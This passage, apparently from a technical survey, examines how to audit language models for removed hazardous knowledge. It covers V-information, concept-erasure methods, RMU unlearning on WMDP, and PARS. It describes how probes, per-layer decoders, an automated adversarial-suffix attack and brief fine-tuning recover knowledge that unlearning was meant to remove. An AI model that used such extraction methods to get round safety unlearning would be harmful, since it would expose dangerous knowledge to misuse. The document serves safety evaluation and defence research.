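Enlarging the family never raises the entropy, with or without the representation, because the best predictor in a larger set is at least as good as the best in a smaller one. But V-information is the difference between these two entropies, and it shrinks whenever the new predictors improve prediction without the representation more than prediction with it.

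For example, suppose Y is 1 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise, and X reveals Y completely. The family V contains four predictors. Three ignore X and assign Y = 1 a probability of 50%, 99% and 1%, respectively. The fourth uses X and assigns the correct value of Y a probability of 99%. V satisfies optional ignorance, because every distribution the fourth predictor can output is also the output of a predictor that ignores X.

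Without X, the best choice is 99/1, which has an expected loss of 0.9 × 0.0145 + 0.1 × 6.644 = 0.677 bits. With X, the fourth predictor has a loss of 0.0145 bits. V-information is therefore about 0.66 bits.

Adding the constant predictor 90/10, which matches the base rate, lowers the best loss without X to 0.469 bits and leaves the best loss with X at 0.0145 bits. V-information therefore falls to about 0.45 bits, even though the larger family predicts just as well from X. The original value was higher only because the original family predicted poorly without X.

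Enlarging V can't lower V-information once V can express the base rate. The V-entropy H_V(Y) then equals the ordinary entropy H(Y), the lowest loss any predictor can achieve without seeing X, so adding predictors can lower only H_V(Y|X). A log-linear family with a constant term meets this condition, but a family that limits how confident its predictors may be might not. An auditor can avoid the problem by adding the base-rate predictor to every family. A certificate of absence for one family then also holds for every smaller family inside it, but guarantees nothing about larger ones.

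### One function can be enough

Adding a single predictor can raise V-information from zero to almost its maximum. In the earlier example with two independent fair bits, the target is 1 when the bits differ, and log-linear V-information is exactly zero. If the family gains one predictor that compares the two bits and gives the right answer a probability of 99%, the best loss falls from 1 bit to 0.0145 bits, and V-information rises to about 0.99 bits.

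If a model's activations hold encrypted answers to four-choice questions, adding one decryption function to the predictor family can raise V-information from near zero to almost 2 bits, no matter how many predictors the family already contained. Counting the predictors that have failed therefore doesn't help estimate how much information the next one will extract.

Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) measured a milder case in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*. They tested steering methods, which shift a language model's internal states to change its behaviour, in this case to make its output less toxic. One existing method, MiMiC, matches the mean and covariance of states from toxic prompts to those of states from non-toxic ones. New probes predicted toxicity from the steered states with 71.3% accuracy, about what the topic of the prompt alone allows. But MiMiC's map is invertible,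 so an attacker who knows the published method can undo it in one extra step. When the researchers did this, probes reached 84.9%, close to the 86.8% for untouched states.

There is a limit on the increase if the new predictors closely resemble old ones. Suppose that for every predictor g in the larger family U there is a predictor f in V such that, for every input x and answer y,

log₂ g[x](y) ≤ log₂ f[x](y) + η

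This means that g never gives an answer more than 2^η times the probability that f gives it. The loss of g is then at most η bits lower than the loss of f, so H_U(Y|X) ≥ H_V(Y|X) − η. Because H_U(Y) ≤ H_V(Y), subtracting gives a transfer rule:

I_U(X→Y) ≤ I_V(X→Y) + η

The rule works for small changes to a probe. Suppose the activations have length at most 10, and the larger family allows the weight vector for each answer to move by at most 0.005. Each score then changes by at most 0.05, and each log probability by at most 0.1, because the softmax's normalising term can also change by up to 0.05. η is therefore 0.1 nats, or about 0.14 bits. A certificate of 0.05 bits for the original family becomes one of 0.19 bits for the larger family, without any new measurements.

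The rule does not usefully limit the increase in usable information when a decryptor is added to the family. If the old predictors give each of four answers a probability of 25% and the new one gives the right answer a probability of 99%, η is log₂(0.99/0.25), or about 1.99 bits. The rule then allows usable information to rise to almost the full 2 bits, as it does in this case.

### Saturation

An auditor who keeps enlarging the family will eventually make the measurement useless for questions of fact. A rich enough family contains a predictor that, like the ideal predictor described earlier, can identify each question and output its answer. V-information then saturates, meaning that it reaches its maximum whether or not the model knew any of the answers.

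In such a case, the knowledge is in the predictor. V-information is defined by the best member of the family, even if nobody could find that member without already having the answers. A lookup table needs 2,000 bits to store the answers to 1,000 four-choice questions, far fewer than the bits in the parameters of even a small neural network.

Saturation can affect linear probes too. Suppose the input distribution is a fixed pool of 1,000 questions and each activation vector has 4,096 coordinates. If the 1,000 vectors are linearly independent, as is common when coordinates far outnumber questions, a linear map can assign any chosen scores to each of them. The log-linear family then contains a predictor that answers every question in the pool correctly with near certainty. Log-linear V-information over that pool is therefore the full 2 bits, even if the model has no knowledge of virology and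 its activations only encode the questions.

Testing a trained probe on new questions partly avoids this. If the facts are arbitrary, such as people's birth years, learning the answers to some questions doesn't help with the others, so a probe that succeeds on new ones must be getting information from the activations. But this measures what one training procedure can learn from one sample, which can be far less than the family's V-information.

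A small family of predictors can miss knowledge that a slightly richer one would extract, while a very large family gives the same high V-information for an informed model and an ignorant one. Between these extremes, an informed model should reach high V-information with simpler predictors than an ignorant one, which is one reason to compare the audited model with a reference model.

### The price of perfect erasure

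Saturation would be impossible if the representation were statistically independent of the target. V-information would then be zero for every family that satisfies optional ignorance, including families that nobody has invented yet. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) gives an upper limit on how much of the representation can survive this. Let X be the original representation, Z the concept and h(X) the edited representation. If h(X) is independent of Z, then

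I(h(X);X) ≤ I(h(X);Z) + I(h(X);X|Z) = I(h(X);X|Z) ≤ H(X|Z)

The equality holds because perfect erasure makes I(h(X);Z) zero. The edited representation can therefore keep at most H(X | Z) bits of information about X, which is the uncertainty about X that remains once Z is known. When X determines Z, this limit equals H(X) − H(Z), so erasure must remove at least H(Z) bits, the entropy of the concept.

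Because of this limit, a language model that can still read its questions can't meet the standard of perfect erasure when the target is the correct answer. Suppose there are 1,024 equally likely questions and four possible answers, each correct for 256 of the questions. The question has 10 bits of entropy, and 8 bits remain once the answer is known, so perfect erasure can keep at most 8 bits of information about the question. One way to keep all 8 is to sort the questions into groups of four, with one question for each answer, and give each group a single code. The code carries no information about the answer, but it also doesn't identify which of the four questions was asked.

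The standard is more realistic for attributes such as gender, which a representation can lose while keeping much of its other content. The paper describes a perfect erasure function for a finite set of representations, each belonging to a single group. If the groups have the same list of probabilities, regardless of order, the function pairs equally likely members across groups and gives each pair the same output, which reaches the upper limit. For two groups with two representations each, all equally likely, it turns four representations into two and keeps 1 of the 2 bits.

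When the groups' probabilities differ, the function has to be partly random. It assigns outputs so that every group produces the same distribution, while keeping as much of the original as it can. Finding the best assignment is computationally hard, so the researchers used an approximation. On synthetic data with known distributions, the function erased the concept completely and, when the groups' probabilities matched, kept as much as the limit allows. On GloVe vectors and OpenAI embeddings, they had to estimate the distributions from samples, so the guarantee depends on that estimate, which is difficult to make in hundreds or thousands of dimensions.

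### Attempts to guard against every predictor

Recent methods for erasing a concept from real representations try to make the two nearly independent through training. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) explains why kernelized erasure was not enough. Kernelized erasure removes what a linear predictor can find in one feature space, but a predictor that is nonlinear in that space can still find the concept. Removing the linear signal would produce independence if the features were approximately Gaussian, but nothing ensures that they are.

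Their method, Obliviator, reduces a measure of dependence called the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, or HSIC. It considers smooth functions of the representation and functions of the attribute, and adds up the squared strengths of the covariances between them. For suitable kernels, including the Gaussian, HSIC is zero exactly when the two are independent. The estimate from n examples is

HSIC = (1/n²) · trace(KHLH)

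K contains the similarities between pairs of representations, L contains the similarities between their attribute labels, and H subtracts the averages. The result is large when examples with similar representations tend to have the same label.

Consider two men and two women, with similarity equal to 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. If both men have one representation and both women have another, HSIC is 0.25. If one man and one woman share each representation, HSIC is zero, and no function can recover gender from the representations of these four people.

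Obliviator trains an encoder to lower the HSIC between its output and the unwanted attribute, while keeping the output dependent on the original representation. A supervised version also uses labels for a task such as predicting profession. After each round, the method rearranges the output to make the useful information easier to preserve, then trains a new encoder. The repetition matters because, with just one encoder of either one or four hidden layers, the accuracy of gender prediction stopped falling before it reached chance.

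On Bias in Bios, a dataset of short biographies, Obliviator reduced gender prediction accuracy to about the majority rate of 53.7%. The best earlier method in the comparison stayed 8 percentage points above that rate on ordinary BERT representations. The last part of the erasure was the slowest. Without profession labels, the whole erasure took about 483 seconds, including 324 seconds to reduce accuracy from 60% to chance. On representations from a version of BERT fine-tuned for the task, the final stage from 63% to chance took about 70 minutes.

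How much erasure damages other information depends on the model. When Akbari and colleagues used profession labels and representations from DeepSeek-LLM-7B, a larger language model, completely erasing gender reduced profession accuracy only mildly. They conclude that much of the damage comes from how a particular model mixes gender with profession, and need not reflect a real-world link between the two.

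*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025) presents LEOPARD, a method that looks for a projection after which men's and women's representations have the same distribution. It uses a distance that is zero only when the whole distributions coincide, which is a stricter condition than the equal means that LEACE produces. The best version applies LEACE first. Because LEOPARD is restricted to projections, it can remove a nonlinear signal only by discarding whole dimensions. With 50 of BERT's 768 dimensions left, gender accuracy was 54.1%, but profession accuracy fell from 80.0% to 54.1%. With 150 dimensions left, gender accuracy was 55.9% and profession accuracy was 65.5%.

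Simai and colleagues' method, published in October 2026, preserves much more. It trains an encoder together with a decoder, which has to reconstruct the original representation from the encoder's output and the person's gender. Because the decoder receives gender separately, the encoder has no need to keep it. The training loss adds two terms:

loss = reconstruction error + λ · HSIC(encoder output, gender)

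The table compares the methods on BERT representations of the biographies. The two Obliviator results come from Simai and colleagues' tests. Saillenfest and Lemberger used different attackers, so small differences between the methods mean little.

| Method | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 99.4% | about 80% |
| LEOPARD, 50 dimensions | 54.1% | 54.1% |
| LEOPARD, 150 dimensions | 55.9% | 65.5% |
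| Obliviator, no profession labels | about 56% | about 56% |
| Obliviator, with profession labels | about 56% | about 61% |
| Simai and colleagues | about 56% | about 74% |

The new method was also faster. Its longest run took about 549 seconds, compared with about 1,506 seconds for 15 rounds of Obliviator without profession labels.

Simai and colleagues prove that their method is optimal under ideal conditions. If reconstruction is perfect and the encoder's output is independent of gender, the output keeps H(X|Z) bits, the most that perfect erasure allows. All of the protection comes from assuming independence, since perfect reconstruction only ensures that no other information is lost. They acknowledge that training on a finite sample may not reach these conditions.

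The theorem also assumes that everything worth keeping is independent of the attribute, but profession and gender are not independent. To test the effect of such dependence, the researchers ran a simulation with four concept values and made one of three useful quantities depend on the concept to varying degrees. Attackers' accuracy stayed near the chance level of 25% throughout. The two unrelated quantities remained almost intact. The third became harder to recover as its dependence on the concept increased, though most of it was still available at moderate levels.

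### What a battery of attackers can show

Researchers test these methods by training several attackers, so the results depend on how strong the attackers are. Akbari and colleagues trained ten: a neural network from three random starting points, and a Gaussian-kernel classifier with seven different settings. They reported the highest accuracy that any of the ten achieved. This is sensible, because one success is enough to show that information remains. If all ten fail, the result shows only that these attackers, trained in this way on this amount of data, found nothing.

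One of their experiments shows that such a failure can be misleading. After erasure with a single four-layer encoder, the neural networks predicted gender no better than chance, while one of the Gaussian-kernel classifiers reached about 80%. When the researchers reduced the number of dimensions and retrained the networks, the networks did about as well as the kernel classifier. The information had still been there, but in a form that made the networks hard to train, so an auditor who used only neural networks would have wrongly reported a successful erasure.

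Akbari and colleagues therefore also checked whether a network with five hidden layers could fit its own training data. By the end of erasure, the network's training accuracy had fallen almost to chance. A flexible network can usually memorise labels if the examples are far enough apart, so this failure suggests that the two groups' representations overlap. It is stronger evidence than a low score on new data, but it still depends on the network and on how well training worked.

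Trying every predictor is also infeasible. A battery could cover a whole family if every member were close to one of the attackers, because the transfer rule would then limit what the rest could extract. But even a linear probe on BERT has 768 weights, and allowing each weight just three values gives about 10^366 combinations. Linear probes don't need such a search, because if the class means are equal, no linear probe can extract the information, but no comparable shortcut is available for neural networks.

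Simai and colleagues' main attacker was a neural network with five hidden layers. They also tested a shallower network, a Gaussian-kernel classifier and a nearest-neighbour classifier, which predicts from the most similar known examples. On the biographies, these additional attackers scored between 54.3% and 56.8%, compared with a majority rate of 53.7%. On a set of tweets labeled by dialect, where the majority rate was 50.1%, the shallower network scored 52.9% but the nearest-neighbour classifier scored 57.3%.

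The leak in the tweets is small on average. With two equally common classes, a predictor that is right 57.3% of the time and assigns that probability to each guess gains only about 0.015 bits. This is a lower limit on what an extractor could get. The researchers also trained each version of their method five times and reported the run with the best balance between erasure and usefulness. A developer can reasonably release that run, but an auditor would need new data to measure its leakage fairly.

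They then tested for independence without training an attacker. They measured HSIC between the erased representations and the dialect labels on new tweets, and compared it with its values after randomly shuffling the labels. If the representations and labels were independent, the test would wrongly report dependence in about 1 of 20 samples. It detected dependence in none of 20 samples with 1,000 tweets each, in 4 with 2,000, and in 13 with 5,000. Some dialect information therefore remained, but an auditor who tested only 1,000 tweets at a time would have missed it.

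## Unlearned hazardous knowledge, read by two kinds of probe

The erasure methods described so far each remove one labeled attribute, such as gender. Hazardous knowledge is a vaguer target because it covers a whole field, such as ways to make a virus spread more easily, and nobody has a complete list of the facts involved. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a test for such knowledge and a method for removing it, called RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning). The paper's linear probes, trained on the resulting models, did barely better than chance. In 2026 Reisizadeh and colleagues trained text-generating probes on models treated with RMU, and these probes recovered hazardous content.

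WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) has 3,668 four-choice questions: 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. To avoid publishing anything dangerous, the experts who wrote them asked about precursors and components of hazardous knowledge, or about neighbouring topics. They also held back 122 biology questions they considered too sensitive to publish. Zephyr-7B, a small open model, scored about the same on the withheld questions as on the public biology questions, both before and after unlearning, so the public questions seem to be a reasonable proxy for the more sensitive ones.

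### How RMU changes a model

RMU fine-tunes the model on two collections of text. For biology, the forget set consists of the research papers behind the questions, and the retain set is ordinary Wikipedia text. The model never trains on the questions themselves. Let M(x) be the activations at a chosen layer of the model in training, and M₀(x) those of the original model. RMU minimises

E‖M(x_forget) − c·u‖² + α · E‖M(x_retain) − M₀(x_retain)‖²

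Here u is a fixed random direction, c sets how far along u the target point lies, and α weights the second term. The first term pushes the activations for every hazardous passage towards this same meaningless point, while the second keeps the activations for harmless text where they were. For Zephyr-7B, Li and colleagues applied this loss at layer 7 of 32 and changed weights only in that layer and the two before it.

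An earlier version of the method used contrasting prompts to push activations away from an expert's and towards a novice's. Li and colleagues then found that the direction didn't matter, and that the effect came from increasing the activations' norm. A likely reason is that later layers rescale their inputs to a standard size, so adding a very large common component makes the differences between passages tiny after rescaling.

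If the first term reached zero, all hazardous passages would have identical activations at layer 7, and later layers could not distinguish one question from another, but training only approaches this. Suppose the activations for different questions still differ in the same ways, but by a hundredth as much. A log-linear probe with weights 100 times as large can then extract everything it could before, so log-linear V-information is unchanged. The model's own later layers can't compensate, because RMU doesn't change their weights. RMU could therefore ruin a model's answers without removing much usable information.

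RMU lowered Zephyr-7B's accuracy on the biology questions from 63.7% to 31.2%, where chance is 25%. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, accuracy fell only from 58.1% to 57.1% overall, but from 52.4% to 25.9% on the virology questions. A predictor that gives each guess a probability equal to its accuracy, and splits the rest evenly among the other answers, gains 0.48 bits per question over chance at 63.7% accuracy and only 0.014 bits at 31.2%.

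RMU is still a common baseline. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (November 2026) used it as the only rival method in tests on two larger models. But its scores vary with the implementation. RMU scored 45.2% on the biology questions when Kim, Shen and colleagues ran it on Zephyr-7B in *TULIP* (2026). In *Null-Space Constrained Low-Rank Adaptation for Response-Specified Large Language Model Unlearning* (2026), it scored 24.7%, but accuracy on MMLU also fell to 23.0%, so the model had lost nearly everything that either test measures. A certificate of absence therefore has to cover a particular model, because the developer's choice of method reveals little about how much knowledge remains.

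### Linear probes on the answer letter

A model's activations may contain knowledge that its answers don't reveal, so Li and colleagues also examined those. At every layer, they trained a linear probe to predict which of the four options, A to D, was correct. They used half of the biology and cybersecurity questions for training and the other half for testing. The probes did only slightly better than chance in both subjects, for both a small and a larger model. Li and colleagues concluded that the method had not merely hidden the knowledge.

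That conclusion is too strong, partly because the test was small. Each half of the biology questions contains about 637, so an accuracy near 25% has a standard error of about 1.7 percentage points. A linear probe on Zephyr-7B's 4,096 coordinates can also fit 637 labels without learning anything general, because it has more coordinates than examples. Its failure on new questions may only mean that 637 examples were too few to find the right direction.

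The choice of target matters more. Shuffling the options would change the letter of the correct one, so the letter is not itself a fact about biology. A linear probe can find the letter only if the model has already compared the question with all four options and encoded the result in a linearly readable form. Much of that comparison presumably happens after layer 7, on inputs that RMU has disturbed. If the comparison fails, V-information about the letter will be near zero, even if the activations still contain much of the model's information about the virus.

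Another test by Li and colleagues fits this explanation. They used an automated attack that searches for a string of characters to add to a prompt so that a model will answer it. On one question from each subject, the attack succeeded against the original Yi-34B, a larger model, in fewer than 50 steps. After unlearning, the model still produced only gibberish when the attack had run for 2,500 steps. A model that had never been trained on virology would more likely give a fluent wrong answer, so the gibberish suggests that RMU had disrupted the model's processing of the topic.

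### A decoder at every layer

Reisizadeh and colleagues changed the target from letters to words. They removed the options from the WMDP biology questions and kept the correct answer as text. At each layer, they then trained a decoder to write the answer from the activations, while the model itself stayed fixed. The decoder W minimises

E[−Σₜ log P_W(aₜ | R(q, a₁ … aₜ₋₁))]

where q is the question, aₜ is the answer's t-th token (a word or part of a word), and R is the layer's activations after the model has read the question and the earlier answer tokens. The decoder starts with the weights of the model's own output layer. It trains on 80% of the questions, and the other 20% are for testing. During a test, the decoder chooses a token, the model reads that token as part of its input, and the decoder uses the new activations to choose the next one.

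They tried this on three benchmarks:

| Benchmark | What the decoder has to write | How the researchers scored it |
|---|---|---|
| TOFU | Answers to 400 questions about 20 invented authors | Whether the answer implies the correct one |
| MUSE-News | Continuations of 100 news articles, and answers to 100 questions about news | Overlap with the true text |
| WMDP-Bio | Answers to hazardous biology questions | Another language model's grade, from 1 to 4 |

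On TOFU, almost all the unlearning methods leaked more through the decoders than through the model's ordinary answers. On MUSE-News, the unlearned models repeated almost none of the articles, but decoders at several layers recovered much of the text. The researchers did not test RMU on MUSE-News.

On WMDP-Bio, the decoders reversed the ranking of the methods. The multiple-choice scores come from an earlier paper, *BLUR* (Reisizadeh, Jia and colleagues, 2025). Of the three methods in both papers' WMDP tests, RMU had the lowest accuracy, at 31.2%, compared with 41.6% for SimNPO and 42.5% for NPO. NPO trains a model to assign the forget set's text a lower probability than the original model did, and SimNPO is a simpler version without that comparison. RMU looked the safest of the three on multiple-choice accuracy, but it leaked substantially more than the others when Reisizadeh and colleagues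 used decoders.

Some of this reversal may reflect damage to the other models. In the *BLUR* paper, accuracy on MMLU was 57.1% after RMU, 47.1% after SimNPO and 40.0% after NPO. A decoder can extract less information from a model that has lost much of its general ability, whether or not the hazardous facts were removed.

At each token the decoder is log-linear, like the linear probes, so we can't assume the decoders succeeded because they belong to a richer family. In the notation of the paper's proofs, the output layer computes WR + b and then applies a softmax, and the probe decoder is a retrained copy of that layer. The letters A to D are tokens, so a decoder trained to predict letters would be much the same as the four-way probe.

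Zephyr-7B has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so a decoder for one layer has about 131 million weights, compared with about 16,000 for a four-way probe. However, most of the extra weights are for tokens that the probe never has to predict. Both use one weight per coordinate for each possible output.

Besides the target, the main change is that the decoder uses the model repeatedly. Each token it chooses goes back through the model's highly nonlinear layers before it chooses the next. Choosing one token from thousands is also nonlinear, as in the earlier attack on erased biographies through a softmax classifier. So the whole procedure for writing an answer is well outside the log-linear family, even though each step is within it. A certificate that mentioned only "linear probes" would not specify whether the extractor may run the model again on its own output.

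Reisizadeh and colleagues' test measures something different from a multiple-choice probe, although they call it strictly stronger. People often recognise a correct answer they couldn't have produced, and the same may be true of a model. If so, the decoder could fail where a probe for the letter succeeds, so an auditor should use both.

The scores also don't convert into bits, because the paper reports text overlap and grades instead of log losses. Both measures can credit a model for things the question makes obvious, such as answering a question about a date with a year.

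### The missing reference model

An auditor could find out how much of a decoder's success comes from its own training by training the same decoder on a reference model. *Simplicity Prevails* (2024), the paper that introduced SimNPO, describes retraining without the forget set as the gold standard where it is available. It is available for TOFU and MUSE, because researchers add those facts by fine-tuning and can easily leave some out, but not for WMDP, where the hazardous knowledge comes from the model's original training. Reisizadeh and colleagues probed original and unlearned models, but no reference model on any of the three benchmarks.

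The omission matters most for TOFU, which has 20 questions about each author. If the 80/20 split is random, the decoder trains on about 16 of the questions about an author and is tested on the other four or so. One of the invented authors is Hina Ameen, who writes about geology and was born in Karachi. A decoder trained on other answers about her has probably seen her name alongside her subject many times. If it then names her when asked for the geology author born in Karachi, it may have learned this from its training questions. The same decoder might do just as well on a reference model.

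The baseline can be high even without a trained probe. Kim and colleagues took a reference model that had never seen the TOFU authors in the forget set and had it predict each token of the answers from the question and the preceding correct tokens. It got 61% right, because much of an answer is predictable from grammar and the wording of the question. Only the remaining 39% of tokens can show whether a model knows the facts.

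They then used the reference model to read the original model's activations. Both models processed the same text. At one layer, the researchers replaced the reference model's activations for the latest token with the original model's, then let the reference model finish the computation. Its accuracy rose from 61% to 100%. Since the reference model had never seen the facts, they must have come from the transplanted activations. This is unsurprising at the last few layers, where the activations already contain the original model's finished prediction. But the earliest layer at which the transplant worked varied widely between tokens, so an audit of a single layer could easily miss some of the facts.

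An auditor could do the same with an unlearned model's activations. If the activations raised the reference model's accuracy above 61%, some of the knowledge must have survived, and it could not have come from a trained probe. A failure would be harder to interpret, because RMU makes activations unusually large and the reference model might be unable to read them even if they contained the answer.

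Repeated sampling needs a baseline too. Reisizadeh and colleagues estimated how often at least one of 64 sampled answers to a TOFU question would reveal the correct answer. The rate was 84.3% for the original model and 96.7% after RMU. RMU seems unlikely to have added knowledge. It probably made the answers more varied, which gives more chances for a correct one, including by luck. Sampling a reference model the same way would show how often a correct answer appears by luck alone.

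### Information that the output layer ignores

Reisizadeh and colleagues explain such hidden leaks with the theorem mentioned earlier, in which the output layer ignores a direction v in the final activations. They write the activations as

R = r₀ + (μ_S + ζ)v + ξ

S is the sensitive content, such as the correct answer, and r₀ is the average activation. μ_S is the average position along v for content S, ζ is the remaining variation along v, and ξ is everything at right angles to v. The direction v is ε-insensitive if moving one unit along it changes all the output layer's scores by the same amount, to within ε, so a small ε means the output barely changes.

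The theorem assumes that ζ has a Gaussian distribution with variance τ², and that ζ and ξ are independent of S and of the context C, meaning the question and any earlier answer tokens. If Z is the output token, then

I(S;R) ≥ ½ log(1 + N(μ_S)/τ²)

I(S;Z|C) ≤ ε² Var(μ_S)

N is entropy power, a measure of spread that equals the variance for a Gaussian quantity. Suppose μ_S is Gaussian with variance 100, τ² is 1 and ε is 0.01. The activations then contain at least 3.3 bits about S, while the output adds at most 0.014 bits to what the context provides.

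The assumptions don't fit an ordinary language model, which computes its activations from the context without randomness. Once C and S are known, ζ is known too, so it can't be independent of them unless it is constant. The theorem therefore describes a model with random noise in its activations. The lower bound also requires S to vary continuously. With four possible answers, μ_S takes at most four values, so its entropy power is zero and the lower bound on the information is also zero.

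The upper bound has a more serious problem, because it measures what the output reveals to someone who already knows the context. If the question determines the answer, that person in principle has no uncertainty about it, so I(S;Z|C) is zero for every model, including one that answers every question correctly. A zero therefore does not show that a model has stopped revealing anything.

The basic idea holds despite these objections, since an output layer can ignore a direction that carries the answer. This explains how tests of the output could miss information that a linear probe could detect, but not why the linear probes on WMDP found almost nothing. If different answers have different average positions along v, their mean activations differ, and the theorem behind LEACE guarantees that log-linear predictors can extract some information. A good enough linear probe on that layer would find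 it.

### Training against the best decoder

Reisizadeh and colleagues propose a method called PARS (probe-adversarial representation suppression), which makes the decoders part of the training. The model's weights θ minimise

L_forget + α·L_retain − (β/k) · Σ_ℓ min_φ L_ℓ(θ, φ)

The first two terms are the same as in NPO with ordinary training on the retain set. In the third, φ is a decoder at layer ℓ, L_ℓ is its loss on the forget set, and the sum covers k chosen layers. The inner minimum selects the best decoder for the current model. Because the third term is subtracted, training pushes the model to make even that decoder's loss high.

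The inner minimum estimates the conditional V-entropy of the forget set's text for log-linear decoders. Raising it lowers V-information, so PARS directly minimises the quantity a certificate would report. PARS has the same weakness as the fairness methods Xu and colleagues attacked, because its training covers only one family of predictors. The training also covers only some layers: 8, 10, 12 and 14 of the small model for TOFU, and 24, 26, 28 and 30 of the larger one for MUSE-News. The decoder found in practice may also be worse than the best one.

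The table shows how much the models' own answers revealed before and after relearning, with lower scores meaning less leakage. Relearning here means 75 steps of fine-tuning on a small part of the forget set. Extractors who can retrain the model form a separate family.

| Method | TOFU answers, before → after | MUSE-News text, before → after | MUSE-News facts, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 22.4 → 31.9 | 22.5 → 73.2 | 53.4 → 57.1 |
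| NPO | 18.6 → 20.4 | 0.3 → 41.5 | 41.3 → 50.1 |
| SimNPO | 15.6 → 22.4 | 13.9 → 78.9 | 47.1 → 52.7 |
| RMU | 17.4 → 26.4 | not tested | not tested |
| SURE | not tested | 0.0 → 39.5 | 38.7 → 49.5 |
| SAM | not tested | 0.0 → 41.3 | 42.3 → 50.1 |
| PARS | 13.0 → 20.4 | 0.9 → 26.8 | 40.1 → 45.3 |

PARS clearly helps on the news articles. After relearning, its score for repeating the text was 26.8, 35% lower than the 41.3 for SAM, a variant of NPO designed to resist relearning. Its score for facts was about 10% lower than SAM's. The paper's summary gives these reductions as 61% and 19%, which don't follow from its tables. The models kept similar amounts of the knowledge they were supposed to retain, with scores of 41.7 for PARS and 42.6 for SAM.

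On TOFU, PARS revealed the least before relearning, though its score of 13.0 is not the perfect forgetting that the paper claims. After relearning, it scored 20.4, the same as NPO, so training against the decoders gave no more protection against relearning than NPO did. PARS did better on the questions about other authors, scoring 34.7 compared with 29.6 for NPO.

Low scores also don't always mean that unlearning succeeded. In the *BLUR* paper, a reference model retrained without the news articles scored 20.8 for repeating their text and 33.1 for facts. Before relearning, PARS still scored above the reference model on facts, but far below it on text. On TOFU, a measure of the model's familiarity with the deleted text fell from −1.8 to −104.6 with PARS, while the other methods stayed between −3.1 and −6.3. An attacker may be able to use such an extreme value to identify which texts the developer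 deleted.

For the earlier question about Elton John's stag party, a decoder at layer 28 recovered the year from the model unlearned with NPO but produced nonsense from the one unlearned with PARS. Layer 28 is one of the four layers PARS trained against, so PARS can succeed most easily there. Reisizadeh and colleagues did not try PARS on WMDP, and it is unknown whether it would remove the hazardous biology that their decoders recovered after RMU.

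## Extractors that may retrain the model

A probe leaves the model's weights unchanged, but anyone who has the weights can train the model further. This matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download. Brief further training can restore answers that unlearning had suppressed, as the relearning scores for PARS and the methods compared with it showed. A certificate that covers only probes doesn't apply to an extractor who can retrain the model.

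### Fine-tuning as a predictive family

Retraining fits the definition of V-information if the family contains every model that the extractor could produce. Let f_θ be the model with weights θ, used as a predictor that takes a question and returns a probability for each answer. For an extractor who can afford k training steps and n examples, the family is

V(θ, k, n) = {f_θ′ : θ′ is reachable from θ with at most k steps and n examples} ∪ {all constant predictors}

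The constant predictors ensure that the family meets the optional ignorance condition. Without them, the family at k = 0 would contain only the released model, whose predictions usually depend on the question, so V-information could be negative.

Research on dataset difficulty already treats fine-tuned models as predictive families. Ethayarajh and colleagues note that most neural models easily meet the definition of a predictive family if fine-tuning leaves no weights frozen. *Data Checklist* uses the fine-tuned language model T5 as its family, and extends the estimate to written answers by averaging the log probabilities of their tokens. One of its tests passes when the estimated V-information is below 0.01 bits, which is much like a certificate of absence. But both papers study data using a fixed model, whereas an auditor compares models on a fixed set of questions.

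In the earlier sections, the model supplied the representation X, and the family V consisted of extractors applied to X. When the extractor may retrain the model, X is only the text of the question, and the model is part of V. Low V-usable information then means that training the starting weights for up to k steps on up to n examples produces no model that predicts the answers much better than the base rate.

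Because the constant predictors already express the base rate, V-information can't fall as the training budget k grows. At k = 0, it measures what the model's own answers reveal. With no limit on training, two networks of the same design can in principle reach the same weights from any starting point. V-information then saturates and is the same for a model with knowledge of virology as for one with random weights.

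Measured V-information can fall with more training because the model overfits. Ethayarajh and colleagues fine-tuned four language models for ten epochs, or passes through the data, on a task about whether one sentence implies another. By the tenth epoch, V-information on new examples was at its lowest for all four, although accuracy had declined only slightly. The models had begun to assign lower probability to the right answers well before they began to get them wrong. An auditor should therefore use separate questions to choose the best checkpoint within the budget, rather than default to the last one.

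### Separating recovery from teaching

The family has to specify which examples the extractor may train on, as well as how many. V-information depends on the best predictor in the family, and the best training examples for a test are the test questions with their answers. A model trained on those would pass whether or not it had known anything beforehand.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, proposed a test that deals with this. They begin with a strict definition of removal. If Y is the answer to a question and U(θ) is the model's weights after unlearning, the information is gone when

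I(U(θ);Y) = 0

The example is whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. The correct year is 1948, and removal means that the weights would not have been predictably different if it had been 1949. Because the answer varies here, a model that never encountered an unguessable fact has zero mutual information with it. This was not the case in the earlier audit, where the answers were fixed.

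Nobody can compute this quantity for a large model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it by retraining. They divide a set of facts into five parts of 157 and apply unlearning to all of them. They then retrain the model on four parts, 628 facts in total, and test it on the fifth. The facts have to be independent, as when learning that Juan Carlos I became King of Spain in 1975 doesn't help date the release of Pac-Man. If the model can answer the test questions after this retraining, the answers must have been in its weights. In that case, unlearning probably suppressed all the facts in a similar way, so undoing the suppression for some undoes it for the rest.

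The researchers mainly used Llama 3 8B and compared three unlearning methods: RMU, training on incorrect answers, and gradient difference, which raises the loss on the forget set while lowering it on other text. Three of their datasets contained facts from the model's original training:

- the years of major events in the 20th century
- questions from MMLU, grouped into categories that share little information
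- 785 biology and cybersecurity questions from WMDP, left after aggressive removal of near-duplicates, such as two questions about the same program in a 2014 Jeep Cherokee

On all three, the unlearned models reached at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model achieved after the same retraining. The unlearning in these tests reduced accuracy on other knowledge by at most 5%. Even when RMU was strong enough to reduce that accuracy to 25%, retraining still recovered much of the information about years. Deeb and Roger also retrained the version of Zephyr-7B that Li and colleagues had released after RMU, and recovered most of the lost accuracy. The linear probes had found almost nothing in Zephyr-7B after RMU.

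A fourth dataset paired random names with random birth years, which the researchers first had to teach the model. As a control, they applied the same retraining to a model that had never seen the birth years. Its accuracy reached at most 31.2%, where chance is 25%. That was the best result from several settings, so some of the excess is probably luck.

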